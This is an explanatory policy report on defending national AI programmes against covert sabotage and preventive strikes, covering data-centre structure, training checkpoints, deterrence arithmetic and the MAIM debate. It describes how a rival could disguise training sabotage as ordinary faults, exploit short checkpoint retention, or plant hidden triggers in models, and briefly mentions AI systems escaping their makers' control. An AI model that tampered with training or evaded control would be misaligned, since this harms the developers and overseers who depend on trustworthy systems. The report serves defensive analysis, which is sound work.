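# Protecting a national AI programme against covert sabotage and preventive attack

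## What a national AI programme consists of and how a rival could attack it

A national AI programme is the set of public and private facilities, suppliers, staff, data and models on which a country's advanced AI development depends. Protecting it means keeping development going and the results trustworthy while a rival tries to delay or ruin the work. The rival may act openly, as Iran did in March 2026 when it attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (Clancy and Naugle, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026). It may also disguise sabotage as ordinary failure, so that a company ends up with a disappointing model after months of work and blames its own engineers. Most public analysis concerns the United States and China, but any country that builds advanced AI or hosts the machines for it faces some version of the problem.

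A national AI programme need not be a government project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts a "US National Project", in which the American government itself races to build advanced AI, with a "Light-Touch" world, close to the present one, in which companies do the work and the government intervenes little. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, sits mainly inside private companies, and the US government has made no clear commitment to protect it or respond to an attack on it. If a rival wants to weaken a state by attacking its AI, a company will therefore usually own the target and pay for its security.

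### The parts of the programme

Advanced AI runs on accelerators, chips that do large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres and outsources their manufacture, mainly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Few countries have more than one or two stages of this supply chain at home, so a national programme nearly always extends abroad.

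The accelerators sit in data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the computing side of a data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, their fast memory and the networks that join them within and between racks. The storage zone holds the raw data, the prepared training data and the finished models. Users and outside data come in through the access zone. The management zone is a small part of the building, but administrators use it to configure the other machines, schedule jobs and watch for anomalies.

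Power and cooling have their own control systems. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on these can also stop the computers, but leave them to a separate document. Clancy and Naugle report that a rack of training servers tends to draw 100 kilowatts or more, and that racks above this level need liquid cooling. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the electricity grid, puts AI training campuses at 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, although the largest it describes as at least partly running are 2 gigawatts. Such a site depends on the grid and can also disturb it, because thousands of chips start and pause together, making its demand swing within seconds. A software event inside a data centre has already disturbed the frequency of a regional grid.

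The rest of the programme is less visible. Training data includes text, computer code, images and video, much of it from the public internet. The code that prepares the data and runs the training relies heavily on shared libraries such as PyTorch, which people outside the company help to maintain. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Gekker and colleagues value the weights at billions of dollars of research and development, yet they are stored as a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. The programme also includes its skilled staff, who hold the passwords. Clancy and Naugle observe that a country can train more such staff, but only slowly and at high cost.

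These parts do not substitute for one another. In Clancy and Naugle's model of national AI capacity, a country rich in accelerators can grow for a while and then stall for lack of electricity or water, because each input takes a different time to expand. An attacker would look for an input that is scarce and slow to replace. Spare chips are little use to the defender if the substation that would power them has been destroyed. The model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it can show what a programme depends on but not which dependencies are largest.

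### How a training run works

A model's weights determine what output it gives for any input. They start out random. At each step of training, the computers take a batch of examples, let the model predict (for a language model, the next fragment of text) and measure how wrong the predictions were. They then work out, for every weight, how a small change would alter the error. The resulting list of values is the gradient, *g*, and the software moves each weight a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

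w(new) = w(old) − η × g

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. In practice, a routine called the optimizer refines the move using running averages of earlier gradients. Pre-training repeats this cycle a very large number of times over a broad collection of data. Post-training, a shorter phase, uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data to make the model follow instructions and behave as its maker intends. Inference is running the finished model for users.

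No single accelerator can hold a modern model and its data. Engineers therefore split the model, the data or both across many GPUs, which exchange gradients or intermediate results at every step, as *FailBench* (2026), a proposal for testing how training systems cope with faults, explains. In the simplest arrangement, each of *N* groups of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch, and the software then averages their gradients:

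g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every copy waits for that average and then applies it, so a single missing contribution can delay all the other copies, and a single wrong one changes them all. Much of the difficulty of protecting a training run comes from this step.

AI training hardware often fails without sabotage. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies Meta's 2024 account of training its largest Llama 3 model as still the most detailed public record of such failures. Over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. One faulty GPU can halt the whole job, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance. The system then has to find the fault, isolate the machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

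For a training run to resume as before, its checkpoint must include the model's weights, the optimizer's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the step counter, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook. For a job on 512 GPUs, the handbook recommends saving a checkpoint every five to ten minutes, first to fast local disks and then to durable shared storage, with recovery in two to five minutes.

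A rough formula gives the cost of these interruptions. If a failure comes on average every *M* minutes, a checkpoint every *c* minutes and a restart takes *r* minutes, then each failure wastes about half a checkpoint interval plus the restart:

share of time lost ≈ (c/2 + r) / M

A training run that saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and takes five minutes to restart loses about 6 per cent of its time if it fails every three hours, and half if it fails every twenty minutes. Failures become more frequent as GPUs are added. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by engineers from Meta and other organisations, reports that ordinary synchronous training on about 100,000 GPUs spent only 44 per cent of its time on useful work. The engineers raised this to 80 per cent by taking only the affected copy of the model offline while the others kept training. A rival who could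 make failures more frequent would slow a programme without causing any single event that looked hostile.

Engineers have become good at working around breakdowns. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a network on which OpenAI trained its recent frontier models, where many links failed during training but very few of the failures stopped a job. This experience helps a defender, but it covers a narrow range of faults. *FailBench*, for instance, tests for crashes, in which a machine stops. Checkpoints may not help against a machine that keeps running and returns slightly wrong numbers. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* advises operators to keep the last three checkpoints and delete the rest. If checkpoints are saved every ten minutes, operators can go back half an hour at most, and tampering that took a week to notice would be in every remaining copy.

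### Terms for attack and defence

Covert sabotage is deliberate damage or degradation by an actor who hides either the act or their own part in it. It includes both an obvious arson by unknown attackers and a spoiled training run that nobody recognises as an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings, is the usual precedent.

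A preventive attack aims to stop a rival gaining a future advantage, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers a strike thought to be imminent. A state can therefore provoke a preventive attack simply by getting ahead, even if it plans no aggression. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of AI that matches human ability could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that great powers facing threats of this kind have sometimes started preventive wars. An act can be both preventive and covert, because "preventive" describes the motive and "covert" the method.

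The central term for the defender is resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover quickly. Its main measures are the capacity kept and the recovery time, which runs from the attack until the programme regains a stated share of its earlier capacity. A programme that keeps 60 per cent of its computing power after an attack and is back to 90 per cent in three months is more resilient than one that keeps 70 per cent but takes two years to reach 90, at least if the race lasts that long. Defenders increase resilience by hardening (making a target harder to damage), dispersal (spreading it over several sites) and redundancy (keeping spare capacity). Dispersal is hard to combine with training, because the chips must exchange results at every step and so work best close together.

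Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, so resilience contributes to it directly. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. That threat depends on attribution (a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, of who was responsible), which a covert attacker tries to prevent.

### The ladder of hostile acts

The best-known account of how a rival might proceed is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes that the threat of sabotage should deter any state from seeking AI dominance alone, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The argument relies on a series of increasingly hostile acts that a rival could take.

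The mildest step is espionage, in which a rival's intelligence services learn what a country is building, where, and how far it has come. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade the training process, the data or the supply of chips, so that the work goes badly for reasons that seem technical. If that achieves too little, the rival may turn to overt cyberattack, for instance on power or cooling, and accept that the victim will notice. The three men also consider physical strikes on data centres, short of a general conflict. The most severe step is wider hostilities, which can extend to targets unrelated to AI.

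The ladder ranks acts by how visible and how escalatory they are, but it does not predict that a state will climb one rung at a time. The lower rungs overlap, because the access a spy uses to read a file may be enough to alter it. Some forms of pressure have no obvious place on the ladder. Clancy and Naugle say a rival's AI capacity can also be degraded through economic coercion, diplomacy, interference with suppliers, and information campaigns that inflame local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that serve them. Such a campaign might delay a site by a year without any intrusion.

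### Theft, tampering and stoppage

The kind of harm matters more to the defender than the rung. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies to AI the long-standing distinction in information security between confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies the model weights, the training data or a secret method breaches confidentiality. The victim can go on training as before, but with a smaller lead.

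Tampering breaches integrity by changing the data, code or weights without permission. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish "model sabotage", which makes the model worse at its work, from "model subversion", which makes it serve the attacker, for example through a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour. They expect performance tests to reveal sabotage fairly easily. That is reasonable for a finished model with a known standard to meet, but a laboratory training a new kind of model cannot be certain how good it should have been.

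Stoppage is the loss of availability, when chips, power, cooling or networks stop working. Banerjee and Aarne think the market covers this problem well, since an outage costs a company money and customers. That incentive is strong for ordinary outages but much weaker for a state's attack on several sites at once, which no single firm has a commercial reason to prepare for. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a policy article by AI Imperative 2030 on American infrastructure, treats continuity of computing as a matter of national security.

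A defence against one of these harms can be useless against another, or make it worse. Encryption keeps a thief from reading the weights but doesn't help a data centre that has lost power. Backups can restore a site after a fire, but if someone has tampered with the model, they may restore the tampered version. Storing extra copies of the weights in distant places shortens recovery but gives a thief more places to steal them from. The focus here is on tampering and stoppage, and theft is included only where a thief's access would make either possible.

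A government defending its AI programme first has to judge how likely an attack is, and from whom, since that determines how much protection is worth having. It then has to decide whether to seek resilience or accept that each side can cripple the other's programme. If it chooses resilience, it must keep the physical plant running through an attack and guard the training process against hidden changes. A red team, a group authorised to act as the adversary, can test whether those defences hold. Protection takes money, computing power and time, all of which are short in a race, so someone has to work out how much of each is needed and then persuade or oblige the private owners to provide it. When an attack comes anyway, the government has to establish who was behind it with enough confidence to act.

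## Judging how likely a preventive attack is

No government has openly attacked another country's AI programme to stop it taking the lead, so nobody can work out the odds from past cases. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 came during a conflict with the United States, so they are weak evidence about a race to build the most advanced AI. Estimates of the danger rely on theories of why states start preventive wars, the history of attacks on nuclear programmes, and exercises and game models.

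### Why a state might attack rather than bargain

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle some division of what they dispute would leave each better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one. Its rival can foresee this, and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

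Some invented numbers show how this works. Two states dispute something worth 100, of which 10 falls due this year and 90 in later years. If they fight now, the declining state has a 0.6 chance of taking everything, and the war costs each side 10:

value of fighting now = 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

A permanent split of 55 to the declining state and 45 to the rising one would suit both, since the rising state can expect only 30 from a war. But by next year the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2, and from then on its rival need offer no more than a war would bring it. Even if the rising state hands over the whole of this year's 10, patience is worth little:

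value of waiting = 10 + (0.2 × 90 − 10) = 18

The declining state therefore attacks, although both governments know all the figures and neither wants war for its own sake.

Patell and Guest (2026) apply the problem to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They consider whether the United States, if it were about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", could credibly promise not to use it to threaten another country's survival. Such an advantage would let it get its way across every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely. A penalty heavy enough to restrain a government today may look trivial beside what it could seize later, so an aggressive government could act with restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word. Intentions also change, because new officials take over and because power may alter the aims of those who hold it. Public promises do not help much, because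 American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seems to gain by it.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which the adversary is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy anyone. A promise then only has to reduce the adversary's fear enough that war no longer looks worthwhile, and it only has to last until the adversary catches up or finds another source of strength.

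Uncertainty can also cause wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Rivals may therefore disagree about who is ahead. Both may also enter a confrontation expecting to win because one does not know that the other has already broken into its systems.

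Experts disagree about whether speeding up the race would reduce the danger. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long, uncertain period before the technology arrives, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which racing states have little reason to offer. It is still useful to the defender as a warning that secrecy about progress can lead a rival to overestimate it.

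### What raises or lowers the pressure to attack

The most systematic treatment comes from Burdette and Demelash, who study the political effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The research organisation RAND published a version of their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The AI newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the study's four main variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

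The expected shift in power depends on how large the advantage from AGI would be, how quickly it would arrive and how long it would last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to risk a war. If AI systems can improve their successors in quick cycles, a small lead might become a large one before anyone can respond. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they also report the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived.

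In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another. He argues that the defender can use decoys, random movement, computers cut off from any network, and alternative ways of delivering its weapons, while the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race still can't be safely invaded, and the strongest motive for preventive war largely disappears. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally don't have this protection.

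Leaders may not accept Fearon's argument, however, and they will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike isn't technically feasible. So a government assessing the danger has to know what the other side's leaders think AI will do, which may differ a good deal from what its own engineers think.

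How much an attack achieves depends on how the rival is building its AI. Destroying or disabling data centres could cause a long delay if progress requires a few enormous ones, but it achieves less if the work can move to other sites or if the decisive ingredient is a method that many people already know. An attacker who wants to stop a model from existing must act before training ends, because destroying the data centre afterwards does not eliminate copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

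A preventive attack risks retaliation and, between nuclear powers, a war that destroys both. Patell and Guest note that a government might accept even this risk if it thought its country's survival was at stake. The threat of retaliation is weaker against covert attacks. Mueller observes that everyone would notice a large missile strike, whereas a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might never be traced to the attacker. Evidence that preventive war is unlikely therefore gives little reason to think that covert sabotage is unlikely too.

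The last variable is whether the rival seems bound to become an enemy anyway. Burdette and Demelash include both armed conflict and excessive demands from a stronger rival. A government that expects either has less to lose by attacking first. That expectation may rest on a misreading of who controls the technology. Patell and Guest recount that after AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind, mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's achievements as an extension of American state power. A private laboratory with no military purpose can therefore add to the danger its country faces.

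Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of a preventive attack is highest when leaders believe AGI will rapidly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to reach it will keep its lead. These beliefs reinforce one another, because a huge advantage that takes twenty years to arrive gives rivals time to negotiate or copy the technology, and a sudden but brief advantage may not be worth a war.

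After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, even though the state about to be left behind has more to fear. A state that already has AGI would have seen what the technology can do, and might expect its new capabilities to reduce its losses in an attack and make success more likely. A state without AGI would have to act on a forecast and attack a rival that may soon be far stronger.

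If they are right, the programme in second place needs protection as much as the leader does, and perhaps more. Much of the American debate starts from the opposite case, in which China sabotages an American project that is pulling ahead. A middle power close to building its own AGI after another country had done so would be similarly exposed.

Other analysts rate the overall danger higher. Patell and Guest describe published views as varying dramatically, with Burdette's work at the low end and the work of Hendrycks, a co-author of the MAIM proposal, at the high end. Much of the disagreement is about what leaders will believe when they decide whether to attack. Those beliefs can change within months as AI improves, so a low estimate made in 2025 may become outdated.

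### An attacker's calculation

A simple inequality brings most of these variables together. An attack pays if

p × d × v > c

where *p* is the chance of success, *d* the delay in months that a successful attack causes, *v* the value to the attacker of one month's delay, and *c* the expected cost of retaliation. Suppose that *p* is 0.6, *d* is 12, *v* is 1 and *c* is 5. The expected gain is 7.2, which exceeds 5, so the attack pays. If the defender can recover in four months, the gain falls to 2.4 and the attack no longer pays. The defender has not made the attack any harder to carry out or threatened any heavier punishment. A shorter recovery time is enough.

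Rearranging the formula gives the defender a target:

break-even delay = c / (p × v) = 5 / 0.6 ≈ 8.3 months

Any recovery faster than this removes the incentive to attack, as long as the other figures hold. But a defence that looked sufficient when engineers designed it can become insufficient if the attacker's beliefs about AGI change. For example, if the attacker's leaders come to believe that each month of delay is worth three times as much, the break-even delay drops to 2.8 months, and a programme that recovers in four months is again worth attacking.

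Secrecy also makes an attack more attractive, by lowering *c*. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 10 on the attacker, and the victim has an even chance of identifying the culprit and responding. Then *c* is 5, as before. If better concealment cuts that chance to one in five, *c* falls to 2, and even a four-month delay makes the attack worthwhile. Fast recovery and good attribution therefore reinforce each other as deterrents.

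The inequality treats every month as equally valuable, although a month may matter far more near the end of a race than at the start. It allows for only one attack, but a saboteur who escapes notice can try again. It also assumes that the victim returns to the same programme with the same determination. No government knows the four numbers. The formula is mainly useful for showing which of these numbers a given defence would change.

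### How planned defences can invite an early attack

Clark quotes the RAND study's recommendation that states invest in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if AGI depends on ever-larger computing sites. Such defences take years to build, and a rival can see them being built. During construction, the rival faces a commitment problem of its own, because an attack that would work now will soon stop working.

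To see the effect, suppose a rival does not yet know whether the programme threatens it. There is an even chance that a month's delay is worth 2 and an even chance that it is worth nothing, so the average is 1, as before. An immediate attack yields 7.2 − 5, or 2.2. But suppose the rival will learn the truth within a year and loses nothing by waiting. If the programme proves dangerous, it can attack then and gain 0.6 × 12 × 2 − 5 = 9.4, and if not, it can leave the programme alone:

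value of waiting = 0.5 × 9.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.7

The rival does better to wait, and half the time it never attacks. Now the defender announces that within six months new sites will cut its recovery time to four months. Once the sites are ready, even an attack on a dangerous programme would gain the rival only 0.6 × 4 × 2 = 4.8, less than the cost of 5. The value of waiting falls to zero, while an immediate attack is still worth 2.2. The announcement therefore leads a rival that would have waited to attack at once.

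Hardening still makes sense, because the finished defences remove the incentive to attack, but the order of work matters. A defender can begin with measures that are quick to complete and hard to observe, such as protected backups and stocks of spare parts, and advertise them once they work. Deterrence by denial requires the rival to know about a defence eventually, but the rival does not need to know in advance when it will be finished.

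New data centres and power lines cannot be hidden in this way. During the exposed period, Mueller's other two approaches to averting attacks matter more: the threat of retaliation, and reassurance through measures such as transparency or shared technology. Reassurance focused on the present rather than the distant future also fits Patell and Guest's point about promises that only need to hold for a while.

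### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid succeeded completely in the sense of *p*, and for years many people cited it as proof that prevention works. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, despite much inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

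An attack can therefore change the target's ambition, which the inequality treats as fixed. It may delay one project and create a more secret and better-funded one. The same could happen with AI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An attack on Chinese data centres might give China's leaders a motive to start racing.

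For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps gathered data on the occasions between 1941 and 2000 when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, an enemy's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so when the two sides had a history of violent conflict, when the state seeking the bomb had a highly autocratic government, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. All three conditions concern how threatening the rival seems, which fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on expectations of conflict. By this standard, an American strike on a Chinese AI programme seems more likely than one on a British programme of equal quality.

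It is important to include attacks that states considered but did not carry out, because decisions not to attack leave few traces. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and decided against it. That case is closer to a contest between today's great powers than Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Retaliation could do far more damage in a conflict between the nuclear-armed states that lead in AI.

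Hardening a site can reduce the number of adversaries able to attack it, even when it doesn't stop the strongest. Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain. The United States still attacked the plant with its heaviest bunker-piercing bombs, but none of Iran's other adversaries could have attempted such an attack with conventional bombs.

An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the resulting delay at a few months, but the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was one to two years. Nobody could settle the question because international inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in open conflict again, so we will probably never know how long Iran would have needed to recover undisturbed.

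In the worked example, the attack would be a clear loss if it caused a delay of three months (1.8 against 5) and a clear gain if it caused a delay of eighteen months (10.8 against 5). If the attacker could not agree on the delay, *d*, after the bombing, it could hardly have known it beforehand. The delay to an AI programme would be even harder to assess, since the weights and methods can survive as files that cannot be seen from the air. This uncertainty might discourage a cautious government, but an already frightened one may assume the longest delay and attack anyway.

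Nuclear history also includes a covert attempt at prevention, Stuxnet, which did not lead to a general conflict. Covert operations may be the more relevant precedent for AI programmes, although the record is biased towards those that were discovered.

### What exercises and game models add

RAND has also run an exercise, Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the president of the United States under the guidance of a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the next turn, a leading American AI company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

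Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they spent much of the discussion on how the government could check them. Their advice depended on their view of the technology. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China.

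This pattern agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding on beliefs, and adds time pressure. People who expect a first-mover advantage also feel they have no time for the usual checks, during which someone might notice that the intelligence was wrong. A company that exaggerates its progress to win government support could frighten both its own government and a foreign one.

Game models use equations in place of human participants. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from mutual restraint. In Root's version, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium (the outcome where neither side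 gains by changing its strategy alone) is mutual sabotage.

The inequality above can produce the same game, using illustrative payoffs that are not Root's. Suppose each month of delay harms the victim exactly as much as it benefits the attacker, and each saboteur also incurs the cost of 5 through sanctions or other reprisals.

| What the two states do | 12-month recovery: payoffs to A and B | 4-month recovery: payoffs to A and B |
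|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only A sabotages | +2.2 and −7.2 | −2.6 and −2.4 |
| Both sabotage | −5 and −5 | −5 and −5 |

When recovery takes twelve months, sabotage raises each state's payoff by 2.2 whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up with a payoff of −5. When recovery takes four months, sabotage lowers each state's payoff by 2.6 whatever the other does, so neither sabotages. Whether an AI race leads to mutual sabotage therefore depends on assumptions about how well sabotage works and how much the saboteur loses by it, and resilience can change those.

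Root then adds complications, including powerful new weapons that might follow from AGI, the possibility of striking first, and repeated rounds of play. Most of these make matters worse. Repetition encourages cooperation in many games because a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. A race that one side might win for good weakens that expectation, since the winner need not fear later rounds. Root finds better conditions for cooperation when he includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, or systems that do not act as their makers intend.

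None of this work yields a probability of attack. Two Moonshots wrote the crisis into its scenario, so its six runs don't show how often such a crisis would arise. All the participants were advising an American president, so the exercise doesn't show how Beijing would reason, and none of them risked a real nuclear exchange if their advice was bad. A game model's exact answers depend on the payoffs and moves its author allowed. Root's model has only two players, so it leaves out a company that hides a breach or an official who refuses an order. Exercises and models are better at showing what a decision depends on, and here both suggest that it depends on beliefs about a lasting advantage.

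### Open discussion of strikes

Preventive attack on AI is now a subject of ordinary policy advice in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute, recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first. If China makes a surprise breakthrough, the paper recommends that the government consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including strikes before China has achieved AGI.

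The case for such strikes is in tension with CNAS's own view that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state must still turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and may fail. The slower and less certain that conversion is, the less a month of delay matters, and the harder it is to justify risking war with a nuclear power. Stokes also acknowledges that AGI may arrive without a clear moment when anyone can say it exists, which would leave no obvious date for a strike meant to come just before it.

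A think tank's advice does not commit the American government, but officials in Beijing can read it when judging whether a conflict is inevitable. It gives them a reason to protect their own data centres and to plan for the reverse case. The advice also calls for diplomatic channels with AGI on the agenda. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

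## Deciding whether to seek resilience or accept mutual vulnerability

A government that fears sabotage can try to make its AI programme hard to cripple, or it can accept that it and its rivals can cripple each other's programmes and rely on that shared vulnerability to keep them all restrained. A government that wants resilience will see backup sites and hardened buildings as ordinary prudence, but one that relies on mutual vulnerability will see some of them as provocative, because rivals have most to fear from a programme they cannot stop.

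### The argument for mutual vulnerability

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the claim that one state's superintelligence project would threaten its rivals' survival. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, they would still be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expected.

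The most worrying scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if research became only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability.

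Because of the commitment problem, rivals would not trust a promise to use such power gently. Hendrycks and colleagues think these rivals would turn to sabotage and that the defender could not prevent it. Data centres above ground currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as a standard build and divert money from chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small one, and expanding it tenfold later would be nearly impossible. Even a buried site would be exposed to insiders, hackers and sabotage during construction. A rival could also threaten something unrelated to AI.

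According to this argument, if every government understands this, none will make a bid for dominance, because each would expect to lose its project before completing it. This standoff can begin without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want it to last for decades, but think it would give states a motive to agree on inspections.

Their reasoning is strong against seeking an invulnerable programme but weaker against seeking a resilient one, because a rival gains little from even a successful attack if the programme recovers quickly.

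### Why MAIM discourages fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to reach understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That treaty limited missile defences and so kept both countries open to retaliation. A superpower with an effective shield could have struck first and then stopped the few missiles its victim had left. Fearing this, the other side might have built more missiles or fired early in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues think even rumours that a data centre was being fortified could persuade a rival that a bid for dominance was coming.

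"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends putting large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with their missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger an urban population. This protects people but not the programme. It may even make an attack more likely, since fear of killing civilians is one reason for a government to hold back.

To prevent mistakes, states would also make clear in advance how they might escalate, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue governments, and use inspections to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day carry out the inspections, reading a site's code and reporting only whether the site complied with the rules.

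The strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose includes strong information security to keep model weights from terrorists. But the access controls and staff checks that keep out terrorists also hinder the foreign intelligence service that, under MAIM, is expected to watch the project and, if necessary, disrupt it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney find it unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. An unsigned comment on the article, written as though by a MAIM author, replies that it is both, because AI projects are vulnerable today and states should keep them vulnerable even as new technology makes them easier to hide or harden. A defender can accept the forecast and still reject the recommendation.

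### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to the proposal within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of their objections is that a state that halts its AI development loses about as much as one that is sabotaged, because both lose the programme. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a determined government little reason to stop.

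Some invented numbers make the objection precise. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the programme, and *L* the extra loss from wrecked equipment. If giving up is worth zero, then

value of racing = (1 − q) × W − q × L

With *W* at 100, *q* at 0.8 and *L* at 5, the expected value of racing is 20 − 4 = 16, so the state keeps racing even though it expects to fail four times out of five.

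Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, would encourage the rival to choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on hardening instead of research. If it refused to negotiate and kept hardening, it would confirm its hostile intentions to other states.

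In the formula, this reply replaces complete surrender with a milder option. Suppose a state can renounce recursion but keep its commercial AI and slower, human-led research, and that these are worth 30. Restraint is then better than racing, which is worth 16. But this works only if the state believes that rivals will leave the permitted work alone, so MAIM needs a credible promise not to attack that work as well as a credible threat.

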